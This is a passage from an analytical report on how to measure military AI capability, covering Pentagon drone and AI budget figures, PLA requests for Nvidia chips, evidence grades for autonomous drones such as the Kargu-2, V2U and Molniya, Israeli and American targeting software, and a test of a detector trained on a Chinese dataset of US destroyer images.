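The two special programmes were to receive "mandatory" money. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress approves ordinary "discretionary" funding in its regular defence bills, but the Pentagon wanted the mandatory money to come through reconciliation, a separate legislative process. The mandatory request totalled $350 billion, and Congress had not passed it by late November. According to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen".

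The Senate's draft moves some of this spending into the regular budget, but only a little of the drone money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which was to receive all $53.6 billion of the Drone Dominance request. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones and other priorities depends on steady funding and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it. Breaking Defense (2026) reported a plan to spend "nearly $55 billion" through DAWG, and anyone who cited that figure as actual spending could be wrong by a factor of more than ten.

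The mandatory money also exaggerates the growth in spending. Requests for autonomous systems appear to have quadrupled in a year, from $13.4 billion to $54.0 billion, but the second figure includes Drone Dominance, which the Pentagon describes as a multi-year investment. Without it, the request is $14.8 billion, an increase of about 10 percent if the two figures cover roughly the same things.

An analyst can easily count some of this money twice, because the budget book lists Drone Dominance both under its own heading and within the lines for autonomous systems and drone defence. Adding all three headings gives $128.2 billion, but the correct total is $74.6 billion. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), a set of slides, assigns the $20.6 billion figure to a different category, "other autonomous and remotely operated systems", so an analyst who took one number from each source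 could easily make a mistake.

Only a small part of the drone money is clearly for software. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $4.5 billion of the $53.6 billion, or 8 percent, to "collaborative autonomy", the software and interfaces that let machines work together. The rest is $16.9 billion for buying drones and encouraging industry, $14.4 billion for drone defence, $13.5 billion for logistics (including leased sites and thousands of containers), and $4.3 billion for personnel and training. Some of the purchased drones would no doubt carry trained software too, but the breakdown doesn't list its cost separately.

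The usual division between research and purchasing doesn't help here either, because all of the Drone Dominance money is in a research account, under prototypes, even though much of it would buy drones. An official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) said the Pentagon can buy items with research money but doesn't typically buy a large lot of one thing that way.

Pentagon spending on AI itself could be anywhere from $2.2 billion to $58.5 billion, depending on what is counted. The lower figure covers research on AI methods. Adding the $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing systems and work makes $9.0 billion, which is probably closest to what most people mean by military AI spending. Another $2.3 billion is for targeting software, the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network. The largest amount, $46.0 billion, is for data centres and other infrastructure over several years, some of it for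 the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon says only that a $2.4 billion line called "AI-Enabled Deterrence" will "accelerate disruptive capabilities".

Comparing the American figure of $58.5 billion with the Chinese estimate of $1.6 billion would be badly misleading, because the American figure is a request from 2026 that includes data centres, while the Chinese one is an estimate of equipment purchases based on contracts from 2020.

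Visible contracts tend to understate spending in China, but they can greatly overstate it in the United States, where published values are often ceilings. Toh and Ayoub describe a 2018 Army contract, worth up to $22 billion, for Microsoft to supply soldiers with augmented-reality headsets. It didn't produce an effective prototype, and the Army later reassigned it to Anduril. An analyst who counted the full $22 billion would have recorded a huge investment in AI, even though the Army had not spent all the money or received a usable product.

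### The Pentagon's list of its own projects

The Pentagon has also had trouble counting its AI projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's first inventory in 2022. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) puts the total at at least 685 projects. The Army had about 232, of which 23 had become procurement programmes, and the Navy had 215, of which about 39 had procurement funding. Across these two services, about 14 percent of the listed projects had reached the purchasing stage.

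GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified work and that the Pentagon had no overall plan for completing it. The auditors also recommended that the Pentagon agree on common terms for AI, which its offices needed in order to count the same things. The Pentagon accepted all seven recommendations and had carried out six by August 2026. It had not yet defined which offices were responsible for what, but officials expected to finish that by April 2027.

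By 2023 the number of unclassified projects had reportedly passed 800. The increase might reflect new projects or a better search for existing ones. Outsiders can't tell which because the inventories are secret, as Toh and Ayoub point out. The number is also a poor guide to spending, since a small trial and the Maven Smart System each count as one project.

AI costs are difficult to establish even for officials with access to the contracts. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials at several federal agencies told auditors that AI-related costs were hard to understand. The Pentagon also has wider accounting problems, and it failed its ninth audit in November 2026. If the Pentagon struggles to list and price its own AI projects, outside analysts can't expect to produce a precise figure for the PLA's.

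### What chips, cloud contracts and data centres reveal

Computing power looks easier to measure than money. Training a large model takes many specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool. A simple formula converts chips into training capacity:

> Training operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

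Analysts estimate the number of chips from sales figures, customs records, export licences and tenders. These sources record transactions rather than users. Nvidia's accounts, for example, show where it billed a customer, but the chips may end up in another country, and a distributor may resell them to an army. Old purchases don't reveal much about current use either, because owners can move chips from one project to another within hours.

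Cloud contracts show that a military rents computing power, but usually not how much of it goes to AI. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion to Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Actual spending may be lower, and the contract covers storage and ordinary software as well as machine learning. An analyst would need the bills, broken down by type of processor, to estimate how much AI work the contract supports.

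Satellite images are most useful for estimating the size of a whole data centre. They show the buildings, cooling equipment, generators and electrical substation, from which an engineer can estimate how much power the site can use. A modern AI chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so a 100-megawatt site can power about 70,000 chips. This estimate could be far too high if the halls are half empty or full of ordinary servers.

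No image can show how much of a civilian data centre the military uses. Bego points out that commercial cloud services also support the AI systems of armed forces, and a military customer may have only an account, with no separate building or room. The same processors could handle civilian work in the morning and analyse satellite photographs of airfields at night. If the armed forces used 1 percent of the 100-megawatt site, they would have the equivalent of 700 chips, but the site would look the same from space as if they used none. The operator's records would show the military's share, but outsiders don't have them, and whether inspectors could get them under a treaty is a separate question.

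Dedicated military sites are easier to identify. The Pentagon wants to build government-owned AI data centres in place of what it describes as fragmented clusters of GPUs bought "on an ad hoc basis". If Congress funds them, outsiders will probably be able to see more of America's military computing than they can now. But the plan also includes contractor-owned facilities, extra commercial capacity for busy periods and small computing centres in containers, so outsiders still couldn't work out America's total military computing power from the visible sites alone.

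### PLA requests for Nvidia chips

The best public evidence that the PLA wants American chips comes from its own procurement notices. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reported that CSET had found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware from 2023 to 2026. They describe three in some detail:

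| Date | What the PLA requested | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips | Not given |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with DeepSeek and Qwen language models |
| July 2025 | A server with Nvidia H20 chips | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" |

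The H100s are subject to American export controls, so the May 2025 request is good evidence that at least one military laboratory wanted chips it wasn't supposed to have. It doesn't show whether the laboratory got them.

The quantities are small. Sixteen H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40 percent of that peak, would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations, which was near the frontier in 2023, would take them about 50 years. However, sixteen H100s are enough to run an existing model. The DeepSeek version named in the request has 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes and fit in the memory of two H100s, so the laboratory could run several copies at once.

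The supercomputer request is also smaller than it sounds. A core hour is one processor core working for one hour, so 10 million core hours would occupy about 1,140 cores for a year. If these are ordinary processor cores, as the term usually implies, about ten to twenty large servers could supply them. The notice may also have required V100 or A100 chips, but the published description gives no number for them.

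McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their evidence "does not allow us to assess the scale" of the PLA's use of American chips. Even if 500 requests had each sought 16 chips and suppliers had delivered them all, the total would be 8,000, while the largest civilian data centres have hundreds of thousands. But the PLA may have obtained more chips through classified purchases or from contractors that bought them privately, and these would not appear in the public notices.

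The article had a policy purpose. CSET published it shortly before 22 April, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to discuss bills to tighten chip controls, and a few months after the Trump administration opened a way to license exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. McFaul and Bresnick don't assess individual bills, but they argue for stronger restrictions. This helps explain why they chose requests for American chips as examples, though it doesn't make the examples less genuine. Many of the notices in their collection required domestic technology, but McFaul and Bresnick don't say how many. If 300 requests named American chips and 100 named Chinese ones, the PLA would look dependent on Nvidia, but if 3,000 named Chinese chips, the American requests would look like exceptions.

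The requests show that some PLA units were willing to use American chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. The clearest examples come from research and simulation, so Huang could still be right about weapons and command networks, where a hidden flaw or a loss of supply would matter most.

McFaul and Bresnick also argue that American computing power reaches the PLA through Chinese models. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, and PLA units have requested systems built on those models. One request from August 2025 was for a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images. A unit that downloads such a model benefits from all the computing power used to train it, even if the unit has only a few chips of its own. Counting military chips therefore understates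 what the PLA gains from civilian computing.

This is also the stronger part of their case for export controls. A laboratory that needs sixteen chips can probably buy them on the grey market or make do with Chinese ones. A company training a frontier model needs tens of thousands, which are much harder to smuggle. Controls could slow the PLA by slowing its civilian suppliers, but they would not affect the models it has already downloaded.

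## Judging whether a system works and is in use

Contracts and chip shipments show what an army has paid for. To learn whether a system works and has reached the troops, analysts need evidence about the system itself, such as film of it flying or wreckage from a crash. Whether it works and whether it is in use are separate questions. In July 2026, a Russian drone that had apparently chosen its own target in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia failed to get round a building, exploded nearby and killed three people. If investigators are right that it chose its own target, Russia is using such drones, but this one didn't do what its makers intended.

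### Grades of evidence

The table ranks eight kinds of evidence about a single system, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A named body claims that the system exists | The claim may describe a plan |
| Parade | An object with a visible size and shape | The object may be a mock-up, and its software is invisible |
| Edited test footage | The system did something at least once | Editors can cut the failures, and an operator may be steering off camera |
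| Observed exercise | Troops operated it at a known time and place | They may have rehearsed, and nobody was trying to stop them |
| Delivery to a unit | Soldiers have it | It may sit in a store, or lack the advertised software |
| Examined wreckage | Parts, wiring and sometimes code | The parts show what the system could do, and whoever holds the wreck chooses what to publish |
| Documented combat use | Troops used it against an enemy | Armies publish more hits than misses, and film rarely shows who chose the target |
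| Measured performance | A success rate, from a known number of attempts | The next battle may be different, and the people counting may have an interest in the result |

The order is only a guide, since readable code from a wreck can reveal more about a drone's software than a film of the drone hitting a truck. Measured performance is also far rarer than the other kinds of evidence, because it requires someone to count the failures.

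The evidence for some claims about a weapon can be stronger than for others. Nobody doubts that Russia uses the Lancet, a small attack drone, in combat. Its maker, ZALA Aero, also says Lancets have hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which would be impressive if the Lancet had steered itself in the final seconds. Ukrainian specialists consulted for *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a Center for Strategic and International Studies report, thought the flight path in film of a strike looked more like a person's steering. A Lancet operator has described switching on an aid called "Ira" for the last part of an attack, so some homing software probably exists, but the film is poor evidence that it guided this strike.

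### Parades and promised swarms

On 3 September 2025 the PLA paraded many unmanned systems through Beijing on trucks, including drones shaped like fighter aircraft, two types of very large underwater drone, and four-legged robots that state media called "wolves". Chinese officials had said beforehand that all the equipment on show was in active service. If so, the parade was also evidence that the equipment had been delivered, but spectators could check only its shape and size. An engineer can estimate how much battery and cargo an underwater drone could hold from its length, but whether it can navigate for weeks without contact depends on software and sensors that spectators could not inspect.

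Later evidence can raise a system's grade. The GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, was carried on a truck in the 2019 Beijing parade. In 2025 the American outlet The War Zone published satellite images that seemed to show several at an air base in Tibet, and that November the Chinese air force released film of one flying beside two crewed jets. Decent public evidence of the drone at a base therefore came about six years after the parade. Even the film doesn't show whether the drone was keeping formation by itself or being controlled from the ground.

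Other systems are displayed but never enter use. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, including an aircraft that would direct up to ten smaller drones and reassign their tasks in flight. In 2023 it announced a partnership with another firm to develop swarm software, which Bondar takes as a sign that Kronshtadt's own attempts had failed. At a 2024 arms show it presented a new airframe but no sign of a working swarm, and Ukrainian soldiers told Bondar's team that they had not encountered one. Bondar argues that Russia readily sends half-finished systems into combat, so the absence of these swarms strongly suggests that they never passed the concept stage. This is a good argument about Russia, but it wouldn't work for the Beijing parade, because China is not fighting a war in which its new drones would appear.

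### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim of autonomous killing comes from a short passage in a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The passage, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes an offensive in spring 2020 in which forces of the UN-backed government pursued troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down the retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel added that operators had programmed such weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Some news outlets then reported that a machine might have hunted people by itself for the first time.

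The passage doesn't establish that, because the word "or" leaves open the possibility that ordinary, remotely piloted aircraft carried out the attacks. A weapon that can attack without a data link may still have had one. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the report doesn't say for certain that such systems killed anyone. Howitzers and rocket launchers also took part in the offensive, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

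Theatrum Belli, a French defence site, notes that war and the pandemic forced the panel's experts to work mostly at a distance, from testimony and social media. It is hard to see how anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic could have established that the drones were flying without an operator.

Turkish denials don't settle the matter either. EurAsian Times reported that the chief executive of STM, the state-owned manufacturer, insisted the drone attacks only after an operator presses a button. But an operator could press a button to release a drone that then finds its own target, and STM advertised machine-learning software for attacking vehicles and people. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes another Turkish official as saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. The UN passage concerns an offensive by Libyan forces,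 however, and nobody has shown whose procedures the drone crews followed.

Two researchers who read the same passage for The Verge disagreed. Zak Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but saw no proof that it had. McDonald's reading seems better. The UN report is reasonable evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but little more than unnamed testimony supports the claim that it chose its own victims. Kallenborn also said that better footage might not have helped, because a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

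Another candidate for the first autonomous killing was reported two years after the event. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that Ukrainian forces once sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they found, and that the drones killed two Russian soldiers. The source is a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, who is more likely to know than a UN panel working from afar but may gain customers from the story. In June the journal wrote that the manufacturer "has confirmed" the deaths. In August, its *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) called the test significant "if confirmed". The second wording is better because a manufacturer can't independently confirm its own claim.

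### What wreckage can show

Ukrainian investigators can take Russian drones apart, so they have much better evidence than the UN panel had. They have repeatedly found Nvidia's Jetson computers, and in August 2026 they reported one in a new cruise missile, the S-71 Monokhrom. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) quotes the military intelligence service's conclusion that the part "may indicate" the use of AI. The part alone doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. UNITED24 Media was similarly careful when it described an upgraded Shahed attack drone containing a Jetson as having "potential" AI capabilities.

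A Jetson board can process video, navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, follow a target that an operator has marked, or search for a target by itself. Calibre Defence notes that many defence companies use these boards, including Helsing and Skydio. Some lists of "AI components" also include parts with even more general uses. Bondar counts 705 AI-relevant parts in Russian unmanned systems, including memory chips and sensors, which a drone could use without machine learning.

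Suppose that 10 of every 100 drones choose their own targets, and all 10 carry a Jetson. Another 30 carry one for navigation or video. Finding a Jetson in a drone then raises the chance that it chooses its own targets from 10 percent to 25 percent (10 in 40). Now suppose that all 10 self-targeting drones also lack an antenna, as do only two of the other 30 with a Jetson. If a drone has a Jetson and no antenna, the chance rises to 83 percent (10 in 12), so in this invented example the missing antenna is stronger evidence than the Jetson.

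In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, could "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). But the V2Us that Ukraine recovered that June and July had modems for the mobile-phone network, so an operator may have been able to watch and intervene. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication. These later wrecks are good evidence for Bondar's conclusion that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

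The evidence that V2Us cooperate is weaker. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that they fly in groups of two to about six. Bondar suggests that they recognise each other by the distinctive markings on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. Bondar also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as evidence of group decision-making. However, an outsider could not tell that the drones had left their route without knowing the plan. V2Us also still carried modems at the time, so operators could have redirected them.

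The attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best-documented case. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of it. About six cheap Molniya drones flew together without transmitting radio signals. They had cameras but no antennas, and investigators found Jetson computers inside. One computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its stored terrain images and the code listing what its makers had trained it to attack. They believe an operator sent the drone to a petrol station, where the software was supposed to pick out something like a propane tank.

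These findings are much stronger evidence together than separately. A missing antenna rules out radio control, but an operator could still steer the drone through a long fibre-optic cable, which emits no signal. Examiners would probably have noticed the cable. A drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, but it would have no use for code that recognises propane tanks.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports on a drone that killed three people. Some doubt remains because most of the evidence came from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in drawing attention to Russia's use of Western chips. The reporters saw the wrecks of two other drones and photographed their computers. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were its Jetson Orin modules, but could not confirm what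 software they had been running. Wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

Even complete wreckage may not show which setting the crew had used. The same camera and computer can follow a target that a person has marked or pick one from a list, and the difference may be a single line in a settings file. In April 2026 Bondar described the Molniya's software as simple homing, in which an operator locked onto a moving shape and the drone followed it without identifying it. By July, drones of the same type were apparently selecting targets. No photograph would have revealed the change, as with the addition of Claude to Maven, and this is also a difficulty for any treaty. The best evidence would be a flight log showing when the software chose a target and whether a person had approved it.

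There is fairly good evidence that the simpler kind of homing is widely used. Bondar says that all mass-produced Molniyas have it, and cites a Russian report of about 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 for the much more expensive Lancet. These figures only count launches, though, and nobody has published how often the software took over or hit anything.

### Israel's targeting software

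Software that recommends targets to officers leaves no wreckage to examine, so outsiders depend on what officials and users say about it. Israel has partly acknowledged using such software. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that a machine had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 fighting, compared with about 50 a year in the past. Later in 2023, the Israeli military described a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, as a way to produce targets quickly.

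The more serious claims come from unnamed insiders. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that a program had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and told The Guardian that the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence.

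Detailed accounts of the same procedure from six officers with direct experience are much better evidence than a brochure, though the officers may have had reasons to blame a machine for decisions that people made. The denial conflicts with their accounts less than it appears to, since a program that scores people by combining records about them could reasonably be called either a database or an AI system. The accounts therefore make it likely that the software was in use, but they don't establish exactly how it worked.

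Abraham's sources also gave a performance figure, which is unusual. They said that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. But officers could lengthen the list by accepting lower scores, which would probably increase the share of errors. The staff checked the names against other intelligence, which may also have been wrong. No outsider has seen the sample, so the 90 percent figure is second-hand.

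### Maven in Iran and Somalia

American officials have spoken more openly about the Maven Smart System. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, striking more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that AI was partly responsible for the pace. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools".

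A named commander's statement during a war is good evidence that the tools were in use, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. Planners normally prepare the targets for an opening attack well in advance, so Maven may have displayed many that analysts had found months or years earlier. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that the war showed how AI can speed up targeting. That is probably true, but the public numbers can't separate the software's effect from that of planning, aircraft and munitions.

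Events also support Steckler's judgement that faster strikes did not bring strategic success. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites an Axios report that Cooper had told Washington by July that the target list was "mostly exhausted". Software that finds targets faster is of little help once most of the worthwhile targets have been hit. In November Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

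The number of targets struck also doesn't show how many of them were correct. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have told journalists that the United States was involved, and press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These explanations imply different things about Maven. If an old record wrongly listed the school as a military site, the original error was human, although the software may have carried it through to a strike faster than anyone could check it. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November, so outsiders can't yet say what part the software played. A single error also can't establish an error rate, and similar errors have happened without AI, as when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988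 and killed 290 people.

In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) uses older data to compare civilian harm before and after Maven arrived at an American base in Somalia. Shabibi dates the arrival to December 2017, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The investigation found no evidence that the software reduced harm. The Intercept published it under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which readers could easily take to mean that AI caused the increase.

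Such a comparison can't isolate Maven's effect, because other things changed too, such as the Trump administration's loosening of the rules for American strikes in Somalia in March 2017. Total deaths could also rise while each strike became safer. If 20 strikes killed 10 civilians in one period and 60 killed 18 in the next, deaths per strike would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not, but the United States keeps the number of Maven-assisted strikes secret. Shabibi's finding is still a useful reply to officials who say that AI makes targeting more accurate, because those officials have access to the data needed for a better study and have not published it.

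Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that no one "checks the answer afterwards". Such checks matter for measurement as much as for ethics, because if an army doesn't investigate what it hit, neither it nor outsiders can know its software's error rate.

### Training a model on a rival's data

Analysts can sometimes test part of a rival's capability themselves. In August 2023 researchers in Berkeley, California, found a Chinese dataset of 608 images on Roboflow, a website where people share data for training image-recognition software. It was called Zhousidun, or "Zeus's shield", the Chinese name for the American navy's Aegis combat system. Most of the images showed American destroyers and some showed allied ships, with boxes drawn around particular parts of the vessels. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments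 of AI Capabilities*, trained a model on the images to see what capability the dataset could support.

They used YOLOv8, a free program that finds objects in pictures and is light enough to run on a small drone. They trained it on 557 of the images and tested it on the other 51. For each object, the program draws a box, which counts as correct if it overlaps the human-drawn box by at least half:

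> Overlap = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

Two boxes of 10 by 10 centimetres, one shifted sideways by 3 centimetres, share 70 square centimetres and together cover 130. Their overlap is 70 divided by 130, or 0.54, which passes. A shift of 4 centimetres lowers it to 0.43, which fails. The researchers then combined precision and recall into a single score from 0 to 1, called mean average precision.

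The program scored 0.926 on the 51 test images, which would be good enough for many uses. But these images came from the same sources as the training images, mainly news sites, military websites and Google Earth. For a harder test, Gupta and colleagues built a computer model of a destroyer in a moderate sea and generated views of it from many angles. The score fell to 0.45, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.26. If the images contained 100 of the labelled parts, the program would report about 30, of which 26 would be correct, and would miss the other 74. Recall was only 0.18 in views from nearly overhead, as a satellite would see the ship.

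Gupta and colleagues conclude that no military would be likely to use a model this poor, but that it would be a good starting point for someone with a few real drone pictures. Both conclusions are sensible, though neither score is very precise. Fifty-one images are a small test, and the researchers report the highest score reached during training. If they used the test images to find that peak, the 0.926 is slightly too high. The lower score may be too low, because a model trained on photographs can fail on computer-generated pictures partly because they look artificial. Performance on real ships in unfamiliar conditions may well be between the two scores.

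The experiment measures how well one detector from 2023 performs with one dataset. A newer detector would probably do better with the same images, so the scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum. They are not an estimate of what the PLA has, which presumably includes better pictures of American ships than those on Google Earth. The name of the account that posted the dataset points to ShanghaiTech University, but Gupta and colleagues admit that its creator could have been a navy scientist, an academic or an undergraduate hoping to impress employers. They nonetheless describe the analysis as a potentially useful predictor of China's machine-learning arsenal, which is too strong a claim for a dataset that may have been a student's project.

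The method is still valuable because other people can repeat it. Gupta and colleagues published their code and trained model, so a sceptic can change the detector or the test pictures and see how that affects the result. Very little other evidence about military machine learning can be checked this way.

### From the laboratory to the front

The fall from 0.926 to 0.45 happened without an enemy trying to fool the software. Decoys can defeat a system that does well in tests. A recogniser might find 90 percent of real guns but also mistake 80 percent of wooden copies for guns, and a test without decoys wouldn't reveal that weakness. If the enemy put out three copies for every gun, the software would flag 90 of 100 real guns and 240 of 300 copies, so only about 27 percent of its targets would be real.

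Developers respond to jamming by moving more of the work on board the drone, which creates a different problem. The V2U without a modem has no control signal to jam, but nobody can correct its mistakes. Ukrainian experts think the Molniyas stayed on course over Zaporizhzhia by using stored pictures of the ground. Snow, smoke or bomb damage could make the ground a poor match for such pictures, and a test of how well the software recognises propane tanks wouldn't reveal this.

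Recognition is only one step in an attack:

> Chance of success = chance of arriving × chance of recognising the target × chance of steering into it × chance of exploding

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying invented values of 60, 93, 70 and 80 percent gives an overall chance of about 31 percent. Improving recognition from 93 to 100 percent would raise this only to 34 percent, so an impressive laboratory result may make little difference at the front. In Zaporizhzhia the drone may have recognised its target but couldn't get round the building, and some of the other drones in the Russian attacks failed to explode.

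Laboratory tests sometimes measure the wrong thing. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle in a Syrian village that people watching the video had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A third man, who survived but lost his right arm, told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home, though the US military rejected his claim. A test of vehicle detection would score Maven's result as correct because there was a vehicle, but the detector could not determine whether the people in it were a threat.

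Developers know that accuracy declines as conditions change. Kronshtadt advertises a system called Mushtra-E that lets drone units retrain their recognition software on their own recent images. With weekly improvements, a mediocre model may soon outperform an excellent one that nobody maintains, so the speed of updates matters.

The most convincing measurement would be a field trial. An army could switch the software off in a random half of its drones, send all of them against similar targets, and count every launch, including the failures. The difference in hit rate between the two halves would be a fair estimate of what the software adds on that front in that month. Armies have good reason to keep such results secret, because the enemy would learn from them where the software fails.

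## Reading official statements and allowing for secrecy and display

Armies seldom publish trial results, but their officers write a great deal about how they expect to fight. Chinese officers and defence academics have written thousands of articles on "intelligentization", the PLA's term for modernising its forces with AI and related technology. Readers can learn from these articles what the PLA wants and what worries its specialists, provided they know who wrote each one, for whom and why.

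### Whose view a text represents

A textbook that several PLA departments have approved is better evidence of official thinking than an article by one colonel. Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, repeats CNA's guideline that authoritative books tend to have chief editors and an editorial committee rather than individually named authors. His War on the Rocks article *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* contrasts *The Science of Military Strategy*, written by thirty-five researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, with *Unrestricted Warfare*, a favourite of less careful analysts in which two colonels give their own views.

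How to read a statement also depends on who published it. Chang points out that the State Council Information Office, a government publicity body, edited and published China's 2015 white paper on military strategy, which many readers took for the work of the defence ministry.

| Text | Good evidence of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Priorities | Too general to show what exists |
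| Textbook by an official committee | Settled doctrine | Often many years old |
| White paper | What the state wants foreigners to believe | Leaves out embarrassing matters |
| *PLA Daily* commentary | Positions the military leadership has approved | Slogans and few details |
| Specialist journal article | Technical problems and debates | One author's opinion, perhaps without access to secret work |

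The most authoritative texts are also the oldest. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, considers the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* the best available, and Chinese officers have suggested to Morris that no new edition is coming. The main textbook on campaigns dates from 2006, before the PLA adopted intelligentization. The PLA issued new guidelines on joint operations in 2020 but hasn't released the full text. An analyst who relied only on the most authoritative books would describe a PLA with almost no AI, so anyone studying the PLA's use of AI has to accept less authoritative sources.

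A single ambiguous word can make even a good source misleading. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that favours arms control, once used *The Science of Military Strategy* to report that China could launch its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. Kulacki (2017), in *Chinese Military Strategy*, describes asking some of the book's writers about this. They said "can" meant only that such a launch would not, in their view, break China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, not that China had the technology or planned to use it. They may have had reasons to reassure a visiting foreigner, but their explanation is plausible because their academy doesn't assess technical capabilities. A Chinese sentence saying that drones "can" choose their own targets has the same ambiguity.

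### Other people's armies and other people's translations

Much Chinese writing about military AI describes American forces. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted an increase in PLA commentary on the American military's wartime use of AI, and a reader could easily mistake a Chinese summary of Project Maven for a Chinese plan. The wording can help distinguish them, because Chinese authors usually call their own forces *wojun*, "our army", and foreign ones *waijun*. Statements about what "advanced militaries" will do are more ambiguous. The PLA can also turn what it describes into plans of its own. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) observed that the PLA's early thinking on AI drew on close study of American projects. A tender or a new training course would be better evidence of such a plan than another article.

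Translation causes further errors. On 30 July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke about military modernisation to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership. *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he wanted more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Three days later, an Indian newspaper published *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026), which explained that unmanned technologies "broadly mean AI tools".

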